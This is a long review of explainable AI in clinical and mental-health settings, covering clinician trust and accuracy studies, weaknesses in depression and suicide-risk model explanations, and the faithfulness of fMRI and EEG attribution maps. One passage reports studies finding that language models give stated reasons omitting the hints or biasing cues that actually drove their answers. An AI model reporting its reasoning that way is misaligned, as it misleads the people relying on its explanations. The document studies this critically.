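Explanations often make clinicians more confident, but in most experiments they have added little accuracy beyond the prediction alone. In an experiment with 457 clinicians, explanations did not clearly protect them against a deliberately biased model. Some studies report better decisions with explanations, but few can rule out that the clinicians simply agreed more often with a model that was usually right, or did better because they were seeing the same cases again.

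### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Studies of clinicians measure their satisfaction with the explanation, their trust in the model, the accuracy of their decisions, and their ability to reject wrong advice. A questionnaire is enough to measure satisfaction and trust. Researchers need cases with known answers to measure accuracy, and cases in which the model is wrong to test whether clinicians reject wrong advice.

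*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026) gave 12 cardiologists a questionnaire. Eleven agreed that a report combining SHAP values with text from a language model "increases trust" in predictions about heart rhythm, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not test whether the reports improved their diagnoses. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) studied trust without a model, by describing a fictitious sepsis tool to its participants.

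Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, point out that people may ignore or reject a correct diagnosis if nobody explains it. Trust is useful in that case, but it does harm when the model is wrong.

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two diagnoses for each of 100 patients, and a model is right about 80 of them. She accepts 70% of the model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. This means she accepts 56 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, so 62 patients get the correct diagnosis. When explanations are added, she accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers. Now 74 patients get the correct diagnosis, although she catches only 2 of the model's 20 errors instead of 6. At a hospital where the model is right about only 40 of 100 patients, the same increase in acceptance would reduce her correct diagnoses from 46 to 42.

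The explanations in this example did not help her decide which answers to accept. They would still appear successful in a study that reported only her average accuracy at the first hospital.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, the model's influence on what a person does. It calls reliance appropriate when a clinician follows the model where it is more accurate than she is and ignores it where it is less accurate. Following a worse answer is over-reliance, and ignoring a better one is under-reliance.

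*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a study with a result like the invented example. Radiologists who saw heat maps diagnosed more accurately than those who did not, but overruled the model's errors less often. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), clinicians followed a model's advice on whether to admit patients to hospital 86% of the time on average. According to Orlowska's thesis on the experiment, half of the predictions they saw were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted about 72% of the wrong ones. Every case came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more critical without one.

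Some studies include no wrong advice, so any increase in agreement with the advice counts as an increase in accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, used only cases in which the advice was correct.

### What 82 user studies measured

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations of working healthcare models. In 75 of them, the participants included people with formal medical training. Only three studied how people with a particular health condition responded. Neural networks made the predictions in 37 studies and tree-based models in 16. Most studies (58) showed participants which features had mattered to the prediction, and the most common methods were SHAP (17 studies)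 and Grad-CAM (7).

The studies measured understanding most often (33 studies), followed by trust (about 30), accuracy or other task performance (23) and satisfaction (11). Most of the 33 relied on participants' ratings of their own understanding, which people tend to overestimate. Only two tested understanding with questionnaires.

The review counts only two studies of reliance, but it defines reliance narrowly, as willingness to hand control to the machine. Six other studies measured how much people changed their answers after seeing an explanation, which is closer to what Nicolson and colleagues mean by reliance. However, a changed answer is not necessarily a better one.

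The studies had 34.5 participants on average. Of the 41 that were purely quantitative, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider too few for meaningful conclusions. They suggest that researchers who can recruit only a few clinicians interview them in depth instead.

### Can explanations expose a biased model?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians cope with a bad model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure and saw their chest X-rays and test results. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

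The clinicians first judged two cases without AI, and their average accuracy was 73.0%. They then received predictions from a standard model for three cases and from a systematically biased model for another three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

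| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the explanations may have helped somewhat. Even at the upper limit, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than without AI. With the standard model, the extra gain of 1.5 points with explanations is also uncertain, because the margin of error on each figure is more than two points.

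The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, conclude that the prediction was unreliable and then disregard it. The results do not show which of these steps went wrong, but they suggest that an explanation can correctly reveal a model's fault without helping the doctor who reads it.

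### Dermatologists and melanoma

Heat maps leave doctors to work out why an area matters. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a deep network that names the features dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two such features, then lists them and outlines where it found them. The diagnosis therefore depends on the listed features, but the outlines come from Grad-CAM, a post hoc method.

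In the study, 116 clinicians had to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations. The predictions raised their accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised it only to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). However, the explanations increased clinicians' trust in the system by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%.

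Clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often once they saw explanations. For images that the system got wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. This increase was not statistically significant, but it gives no evidence that the explanations helped clinicians catch errors. In the final phase, clinicians could see the system's confidence in each prediction, but their trust did not depend on it. Their average trust score was 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

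A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images each. Their accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Over 16 images, that gain is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

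All the dermatologists first saw the images with predictions alone, then the same images with explanations. They may have improved because they were looking a second time or had become used to the task. The researchers respond that doctors are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered the images, but they could still have improved through practice. A group that saw the predictions twice without explanations would have shown whether the explanations caused the improvement.

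### Other tests of accuracy

Two smaller experiments also introduced predictions first and explanations last. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with heat maps. In the other, Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their deep network explained each of its own estimates by showing similar parts of its training images.

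| Study | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 (accuracy) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, 2025 (accuracy) | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans (accuracy) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of fetus (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

Only the 2025 melanoma study found a statistically significant gain from the explanations. The ultrasound study had ten participants, so it could have missed a worthwhile gain.

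In the ultrasound study, the effect of explanations also varied widely between participants. One participant agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Participants who found the explanations helpful were more likely to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

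Participants would have done better by copying the model, whose average error was 9.4 days. When shown explanations, they ignored model estimates that were better than their own more than twice as often as they followed worse ones. The explanations did not significantly increase their trust, and by the end of the study they were less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their work.

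Limited evidence suggests that explanations can make doctors more sceptical when a model is wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the deep network was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. Useful explanations should produce this pattern, but the standard errors were large, and accuracy followed similar trends in both groups.

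### SHAP charts and clinical language

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians received advice on prescribing blood products before surgery. They made each decision before and after seeing the advice, which came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Each doctor judged six cases in each format, and the order of the formats varied.

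Doctors accepted the model's advice most when it came with a clinical explanation. The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is 0 if a doctor keeps her original estimate and 1 if she adopts the model's. Among senior doctors, the average was 0.34 for the advice alone, 0.57 with SHAP, and 0.73 with both SHAP and the clinical explanation. Trust, satisfaction and usability scores also rose.

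These figures show that the clinical explanations were persuasive, not that they improved decisions. Explanations in clinical language may also include medical knowledge that the model did not use. If SHAP attributes part of a prediction to a low haemoglobin level, for instance, the text might add that anaemia makes surgery riskier. That is true and reassuring, but it doesn't further explain how the model reached its output.

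Explanations do not always make advice more persuasive. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 32 physicians each estimated the chances of survival for 59 patients under a time limit. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one.

The format of an explanation can matter more than the method behind it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested medical students and members of the public, who stood in for patients. Participants reported that they understood and trusted explanations from a method called Occlusion-1 more than those from SHAP. But when the researchers took format into account, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 written as text over SHAP drawn as a chart, so much of the apparent preference for Occlusion-1 was a preference for text.

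### What cardiologists want from an explanation

Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 clinicians in Germany (12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist). The participants looked at a random forest's prediction, based on seven blood measurements, that one patient's heart failure was about to get worse. They preferred a SHAP bar chart to a table of counterfactuals and to an Anchors explanation, which gives a short rule that is enough to produce the prediction.

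Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first because they could take in the chart quickly. The counterfactuals took longer to understand, and six people misread the three alternative scenarios as successive measurements of the same patient. Some of the scenarios made little medical sense. One cardiologist said the sodium level in one would be "incompatible with life" and warned that another might lead someone to give an unnecessary transfusion. Most participants found the Anchors rule too simple because it mentioned only two measurements, both of which they already knew were important.

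They asked for normal ranges beside each value and for trends over time, because a steep rise can matter more than a single reading. Eight wanted a combination of methods. One suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and the counterfactuals on request.

These requests are useful to designers, but the interviews could not show how participants would handle a misleading explanation. Everyone saw the same case, and two experienced cardiologists had already checked that the case and its explanations were clinically plausible. Ten participants remarked that the SHAP chart matched their own judgement. Nine thought it gave them information about how reliable the prediction was, although SHAP values cannot show whether a model's output is correct.

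### Why do the results differ?

**Model quality** probably explains part of the difference. In both melanoma studies, the system's accuracy on its test images (81% in 2024 and 86.5% in 2025) was higher than the clinicians' accuracy, even when they had explanations, so anything that made them agree with it more would tend to improve their scores. In contrast, agreeing with Jabbour and colleagues' biased model made clinicians less accurate.

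**Format and workload** also changed between the two melanoma studies. In 2024, clinicians saw every feature the system had detected, including doubtful ones, and had to rate their trust and confidence for each image. In 2025, they saw only the explanation the system was most confident about and only had to give a diagnosis. The researchers think these changes helped, but they also switched to a better model at the same time, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

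Clinicians' **expertise** does not consistently affect how much explanations help them. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, but the 2025 study found no link between years in dermatology and the benefit from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite an X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped people who were not experts in the task but did not significantly help experts. Non-experts may learn from an explanation what to look for, but they are also less able to recognize a bad explanation.

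Whether a doctor can check an explanation depends on the task. A dermatologist who reads that a lesion has black dots at its edge can look for them. The sonographers had no routine way to check the model's comparisons because they do not normally estimate the age of a fetus by eye, and some found that the comparisons did not match their own way of judging the images. Nicolson and colleagues also mention research on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

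### How to isolate the effect of an explanation

A convincing experiment would give different groups of clinicians the same cases and predictions, and vary only the explanation. One group would see no explanation, another would see the real one, and a third would see a fake one that looked just as detailed, such as an explanation taken from another patient. If the real and fake explanations had the same effect, the clinicians would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. A further group without AI would show whether the predictions improved decisions at all.

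Two studies from 2026 use parts of this design. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from a language model: a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist worked in only one condition, so practice in an earlier condition could not make the explanations look more helpful. However, no group received irrelevant reasoning, so the study cannot separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of a longer answer.

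*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* included fake explanations in ten cases. The researchers shuffled the features and their contributions, then showed the result to clinicians alongside the deep network's recommended insulin dose without telling them the explanation was faulty. Before clinicians saw the explanations, experts removed any combinations that could have been medically plausible. This makes the test easier than it would be in practice, where plausible but wrong explanations are the most dangerous.

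The cases would also have to include enough wrong predictions, with results for right and wrong predictions reported separately. This takes many participants. Even with more than 450 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues could not rule out either a small harm or a benefit of seven percentage points on the biased cases. A hospital deciding whether to show explanations would need to know how many more of the model's errors its doctors catch with real explanations than with fake ones, and how many more of the model's correct answers they reject.

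## What do explanations show in models of depression, suicide risk and other psychological states?

Explanations of these models usually name symptoms or words that a psychologist would expect, but few studies tested whether the models relied on them. Sometimes the expected words were prominent only because of how the researchers had selected or labelled their data. When language models explain their own outputs, they mostly describe accurately what a person said, but this does not show why they produced those outputs.

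### Questionnaires and health records

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo, 2025) reviewed 20 studies that used machine learning to detect depression. Of these, 70% used only SHAP, 15% used only LIME, 5% used both and 10% used neither. Health records were the most common data (45%), followed by questionnaires (30%).

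More than half of the studies used XGBoost, so most of these explanations describe tree ensembles. Only three studies used a deep network, of a type designed for graph data. Researchers almost never validated their models on external data. They usually tested a model on held-out parts of its own dataset, so an explanation could describe a quirk of one clinic's records without anyone noticing.

The review also found that models explained with both SHAP and LIME had a higher average F1 score (0.88) than those explained with SHAP alone (0.82) or LIME alone (0.76). F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real cases it detects. These post hoc methods don't change a model's predictions, so they cannot raise its score. Trelles and colleagues suggest that teams that use both methods are probably more careful in general. But by their percentages, only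 one of the 20 studies combined the methods, so the result may reflect little more than that study.

The F1 score measures how well a model's predictions match diagnoses, not whether its explanations are accurate. A model could score 0.97 even if its explanations were wrong for every patient.

Another problem with questionnaire models is that the inputs may already contain the answer. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, scores nine symptoms from 0 to 3 each and adds up the scores. Suppose a model predicts this total from the nine answers and learns to add them up. A person who scores 3 for poor sleep, where the average is 1, gets a SHAP value of 2 for sleep. This explanation is faithful to the model, but it only repeats the scoring rule. To learn something new about depression, researchers would need to predict an outcome that the questionnaire does not define, such as a later diagnosis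 by a clinician.

Sun (2026), in *Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers*, turned each patient's record into a written description so that a language network trained on clinical text could classify it. The network was right 90.2% of the time on one public dataset, and Sun used SHAP and LIME to identify the most influential attributes. Such records include medication and type of therapy, which may predict a diagnosis well because a clinician has already made it.

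### Suicidal posts selected for the word "covid"

Bouktif, Khanday and Ouni (2025), in *Explainable Predictive Model for Suicidal Ideation During COVID-19*, started with 348,110 Reddit posts already labelled as suicidal or not. They kept only posts that contained words such as "covid", "lockdown" or "quarantine", expressed negative emotions and scored above 0.5 on an automatic measure of toxicity. This left 3,154 posts, 1,338 of them labelled suicidal.

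Their model combined three kinds of deep network and classified 93.65% of the posts correctly. LIME and SHAP put "covid" among the words most important to the model, along with "life", "die" and "myself". The researchers concluded that the pandemic had increased suicidal thinking. They cross-validated the model, repeatedly training it on nine tenths of the posts and testing it on the rest, but they report no test of the explanations.

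The word "covid" was common in these posts because the researchers had searched for it. The network may still have used the word to separate suicidal posts from the others, but this would not show that suicidal thinking had become more common, because all the posts had passed the same filter. Showing an increase would require comparing the share of suicidal posts before and during the pandemic, in a sample chosen without regard to topic. The researchers also found that suicidal posts about COVID-19 used different phrases from other suicidal posts, which is to be expected because one group was selected for its vocabulary.

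It is easier to check whether the network used the word "covid". The researchers could replace it with the name of another illness in each post and see whether the score changes. A large change would support the explanation of the network, but not the conclusion about the pandemic.

### Words, voices and faces

Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026), in *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, were more careful about what their explanations covered. They used recordings of 180 people talking to a virtual interviewer controlled by a hidden person. Of these people, 56 scored at least 10 on the PHQ-8, an eight-question version of the PHQ-9. They converted each interview into 680 numbers describing the participant's words, face and voice.

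Their final ensemble averaged the probabilities of depression that separate neural networks estimated from each of the three sources. They also trained two tree ensembles, XGBoost and LightGBM, on all 680 numbers together. They applied SHAP and LIME only to XGBoost and state that these analyses do not directly explain the neural ensemble.

To examine the neural ensemble and LightGBM, they used a kind of deletion test for whole groups of inputs. They shuffled one source at a time among the participants, which could, for example, pair one person's words and face with someone else's voice. They repeated this 500 times per source and measured how much the predictions worsened.

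| Model and measure | Words | Voice | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, share of SHAP attribution | 51.0% | 43.5% | 5.5% |
| LightGBM, fall in AUC after shuffling | Below 0.057 | 0.005 | 0.057 |
| Neural ensemble, fall in AUC after shuffling | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

SHAP assigns the voice about eight times as much importance as the face, yet shuffling the voice data hardly affects LightGBM's accuracy. Both results can be correct because they concern different models, and because SHAP measures how much an input changes the output, while shuffling measures how much it adds to accuracy. A model's output can depend heavily on people's voices without being any more accurate as a result. Still, using the SHAP chart to explain the neural ensemble would be badly misleading about the face.

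We can learn little about depression from these figures because the models predicted very poorly. The neural ensemble had an AUC of 0.558, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and it detected only 23 of the 56 people with high scores.

Many published scores on such interviews may be too high. Researchers often create extra training data by blending real participants into artificial ones. When Hamza-Cherif and Settouti deliberately included people from the test set in the blends, F1 scores rose by 27 to 33 percentage points. Readers often judge a model's explanation worth studying because the model scores well, but here the high score would have come from test data leaking into the training data. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti also removed the interviewer's words, because models may learn from the questions instead of the answers.

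### Symptom lists and words marked by experts

Many studies judge an explanation by whether it matches a list of recognized symptoms. In *Hacia la interpretabilidad de la detección anticipada de riesgos de depresión* (2025), for example, a specialist compared a language model's answers with the symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory, another standard questionnaire. This comparison can show that an explanation makes clinical sense, but if a model relies on a cue unrelated to the symptoms, an explanation that accurately identifies that cue will not match the list.

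Other studies compare explanations with passages that people have marked. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) scores language models' explanations of social media posts by how much of the text marked by experts they include, whether they name the right symptoms and how coherent they are. It calls the first measure "faithfulness", but in this report's terms, agreement with experts is plausibility. Because the measure rewards recall, an explanation that quoted the whole post would get a perfect score.

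*Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) describes a 2026 competition on suicide risk in which each system must assign a Reddit post one of four risk levels, extract the phrases that support that level, and identify which of 24 related factors apply. The risk level counts for 40% of the final score and the other two tasks for 30% each.

*Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Tung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 0.81 for risk levels, 0.76 for phrases and 0.56 for factors. The system has a separate component for each task, and a rule keeps the phrases consistent with the predicted risk. The phrases may help a moderator find the relevant part of a long post, but they cannot show what led the system to its prediction, because a different component selects them to fit it. A system could also get full marks in the competition even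 if its phrases had no influence on its predicted risk level.

The factor scores are also less certain than they look because some factors appear in only eight posts, according to *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths* (2026). The competition weights all 24 factors equally, so a few posts can noticeably change the result.

Passages that a model cites but annotators did not mark are also hard to interpret. *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that language models cited far more of these passages without a system that first retrieved relevant parts of the interview. The paper attributes this to hallucination. The models may have invented some of the passages, but others may have been real statements that the models used and the annotators considered unimportant.

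### What ratings can establish

In *R-GCRED*, Saidi and Almulla (2026) asked people to rate explanations. Their system gives a language model, GPT-4.1, one segment of an interview at a time, with the most similar entries from a list of depression symptoms. For each symptom it finds, GPT-4.1 returns an item containing a quotation, an intensity, a short reason, and whether the text supports or contradicts the symptom. The system then removes items with unsupported evidence, and a small neural network predicts depression from summary statistics of the remaining items. The list of items serves as the explanation.

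| What people rated | LIME | SHAP | R-GCRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable to the text | 3.38 | 3.72 | 4.61 |
| Relevant to symptoms | 3.45 | 3.69 | 4.52 |
| Clear | 3.51 | 3.77 | 4.39 |
| Useful for decisions | 3.34 | 3.55 | 4.31 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.68 | 4.46 |

These ratings suggest that people prefer quotations sorted by symptom to a list of weighted words. The criteria give that format an advantage, since SHAP and LIME neither name symptoms nor quote sentences, and R-GCRED's lead over SHAP is largest for traceability. Saidi and Almulla do not report the number of raters or the number of cases they saw, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

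The ratings cannot establish that R-GCRED's explanations are more faithful, because a rater can check that a quotation appears in the interview but not whether the network's prediction depended on it. Saidi and Almulla describe a criterion closer to faithfulness, whether an explanation stays aligned with the evidence behind the prediction, but their results table reports clarity instead.

In a separate evaluation, two psychologists and a psychiatrist, one of them a co-author, rated 120 pieces of extracted evidence an average of 4.04 out of 5. Saidi and Almulla also report that their check reduced unsupported evidence from 7.6% to 1.9% of items, but the table with those figures is headed "Expected robustness analysis", so they may be projections rather than measurements.

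Both evaluations concern the step from interview to evidence. The researchers could test the step from evidence to prediction by removing one item of evidence before it reaches the network and measuring how far the predicted risk falls. If removing the most prominent quotation left the predicted risk unchanged, a clinician should not treat that quotation as the reason for the prediction.

### Removing the evidence

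*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares versions of integrated gradients on a model that detects signs of psychological and social processes in text. It uses deletion tests, with the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores introduced earlier. Both tests rank words by the absolute size of their attributions, so the top words can include some that counted against the output. Deleting those words raises the model's output score, which can cancel part of the fall from deleting the others. For a model that detects depression, testers would get a clearer result by separately removing the words that count for and against depression.

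Deleting words is also a crude way to change what a person has said. If someone says "I'm not hopeless", removing "not" reverses the meaning. *EviDial* (2026) instead edits the evidence in depression interviews and specifies how a system's assessment of it should change:

- **The evidence disappears**, or the speaker later takes it back: the system should find no evidence of the symptom.
- **The speaker denies the symptom:** the system should find sufficient evidence against it.
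- **The speaker mentions the same symptom in someone else**, while the original evidence remains: the assessment should stay the same.
- **The speaker contradicts the earlier statement:** the system should report a conflict.

These tests run the model on altered interviews and don't use attribution. They can reveal that a model reacts to the word "hopeless" regardless of who feels hopeless or when. However, the expected results reflect how the researchers made each edit and are not independently verified labels for the original interviews.

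### When a language model writes its own reasons

Language models can classify a post or interview and then explain their answer in ordinary sentences. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) checked these explanations against interviews about post-traumatic stress disorder. Two of the models, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1-70B, estimated severity more accurately than human raters when compared with participants' questionnaire scores. Three graduate students examined 359 claims in the models' explanations for 50 interviews. They found that the person interviewed had directly mentioned 88.9% of the claims, 6.4% were inferences and 3.6% had no support. They could not agree on the rest.

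The paper calls this a test of faithfulness, but it tests whether the reasons are true to the interview, not whether the model relied on them. A model might correctly report that someone has nightmares, yet base its estimate mainly on how long the person talked. The result is still useful to a clinician, who can look up the statements and judge them independently of the model. A model can also draw an overstated conclusion from accurate statements. *MiraMind* (2025), which tests mental-health reasoning on 13 datasets, found that language models share a lack of restraint, which includes drawing conclusions more certain or severe than the evidence warrants.

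To find out whether a model's written reasons describe what drove its answer, researchers have to change the question or the reasoning and observe the effect. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several such experiments from outside mental health. Turpin and colleagues added biasing information to questions and found that models often gave reasons that never mentioned it. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the final answer changed. An answer that stays the same probably did not depend on the reasoning. A later study examined cases in which models trained to reason at length had demonstrably used hints, and found that the models mentioned the hints in fewer than 20% of them.

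The same test would be simple to run on psychiatric interviews. A researcher could add a note that the referring doctor suspects severe illness, then check whether the model's estimate rises and whether its reasons include the note. If the estimate rises but the reasons include only the patient's nightmares, the clinician would mistake the estimate for an independent second opinion when it partly repeats the referring doctor's.

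Studies disagree on whether attribution methods are more faithful than a language model's own explanations. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four language models to pick out the words behind their answers. The models' selections did well on tests of faithfulness, while attribution methods tended to highlight formatting and structural elements of the text. That is not necessarily an error, because a language model may really respond to formatting. However, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues that found attributions more faithful than the models' own explanations. These studies don't establish which approach is better for depression or suicide risk, so researchers would have to test both on the model they intend to use.

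### From a word the model used to a sign of depression

Suppose a deletion test confirms that a model relies on the word "diagnosed" to identify depressed people on social media. Many people with depression write about their diagnosis, so the word can predict the label well. But it is not a symptom, and it cannot help find people who do not yet know they are depressed. More than 80% of the studies surveyed in *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection on Social Media* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan, 2026) used data from Reddit or X, so this kind of disclosure could affect much of the field.

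Even a word unrelated to diagnosis or treatment predicts only the label the researchers used. In interview studies, that label is often a questionnaire score of 10 or more, which measures reported symptoms rather than a clinician's diagnosis. The labels can also be inconsistent. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti found that the official files of a related interview collection listed 20 of 275 people as not depressed even though they scored at least 10.

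Reviewing a model's errors can help distinguish wrong labels from faulty reasoning. *DepressLLM* (2025) describes a language model that predicts scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, from people's accounts of their lives. Its developers examined which words influenced its predictions and had psychiatrists review the errors it made with high confidence. If the psychiatrists agree with the model rather than the questionnaire, the label may be wrong. Otherwise, the words the model relied on are poor candidates for signs of depression.

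To show that a word is a sign of depression, researchers need evidence from people as well as from the model. They should choose the word in advance and count how often it appears in the speech or writing of a new group, whom clinicians have assessed without seeing the text. The depressed and non-depressed people should be similar in age and background and speak or write about similar topics. Comparing depressed people with people who are anxious or grieving would show whether the word is specific to depression or common to distress in general. Trelles and colleagues find that current language-based methods cannot make this distinction.

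Following the same people over time would provide stronger evidence. If they use the word more often before an episode of depression and less often after recovery, it could serve as a warning sign even if nobody knows why. Showing that the word reflects a particular way of thinking, such as hopelessness, would require measuring that way of thinking separately.

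## What do explanations of brain-signal models reveal about the mind?

An explanation of a brain-signal model can show which parts of a recording the model relied on, but those parts do not necessarily come from the brain areas that produce the mental state. When researchers compared nine explanation methods on brain scans, the methods that were more faithful to the model's decisions gave maps that agreed less with other studies' findings about the brain. A faithful map can highlight an area whose activity is unrelated to the mental state.

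In mental state decoding, researchers record people's brain activity during a task and train a network to predict what each person was seeing, feeling or doing. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks activity through changes in local blood flow and divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. After training, researchers compute an attribution for each voxel or electrode and read the results as a map of the brain areas involved. Bhavna, Akhter and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep-learning framework*, applied this approach to children as young as three, using connections between brain regions to predict how well the children understood that others can hold false beliefs.

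The network learns to predict which task a person was doing, not their mental state. *Challenges for cognitive decoding using deep learning methods* (2021) defines a cognitive state as an unobservable construct of psychological theory. An explanation map can therefore correctly show which brain signals the network used, even when those signals reflect a difference between the tasks other than the mental state.

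An early study by Sturm and colleagues (2016) applied LRP, which passes a network's output back to its inputs, to EEG recordings of motor imagery, in which people imagine a movement without making it. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) write in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* that LRP identified the parts of the scalp relevant to the network. LRP can map these parts separately for each imagined movement, whereas a linear decoder's weights are the same for all of them.

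Relevance over the brain's movement areas may reflect muscle activity rather than brain activity, because people may tense a muscle while imagining a movement and EEG electrodes pick this up. In related work on balance, Sujatha Ravindran and colleagues found that a network learned from such artefacts when nobody had removed them.

### Faithful maps that match other brain research less well

In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) trained convolutional networks on three fMRI datasets and tested them on people whose data were not used in training.

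| Dataset | People | What the network had to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and rejection | 58 | Heat on the forearm; thinking about a break-up | 89.3% | 50% |
| Movement | 44 | Left hand, right hand, left foot, right foot, tongue | 96.2% | 20% |
| Working memory | 44 | Pictures of bodies, faces, places or tools | 77.8% | 25% |

The researchers trained ten networks per dataset, varying only the random starting point and the split of the training data, and combined the attributions from all ten.

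To measure plausibility, they compared each map with two references. One was a standard statistical analysis of the same scans, the general linear model (GLM), which tests each voxel separately for an association with the mental state. The other came from NeuroQuery, a program that uses 13,459 published studies to predict where activity will appear for a phrase such as "face perception". Because a network can recognize a state by reduced as well as increased activity, they scored similarity by mutual information, which measures how strongly two maps are related even if the relationship is not a straight line. Ordinary correlation gave the same pattern of results.

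They measured faithfulness with a deletion test. They set the highest-ranked voxels to zero, up to half the brain, and recorded how many had been removed when accuracy first fell to chance. A method counted as more faithful if this took fewer voxels. They also ran two scrambling tests, one with random weights and one with shuffled training labels.

| Methods | Matched other brain evidence | Faithful | Passed both scrambling tests |
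|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | Yes | No | No |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, LRP, input times gradient | No | Yes | No |

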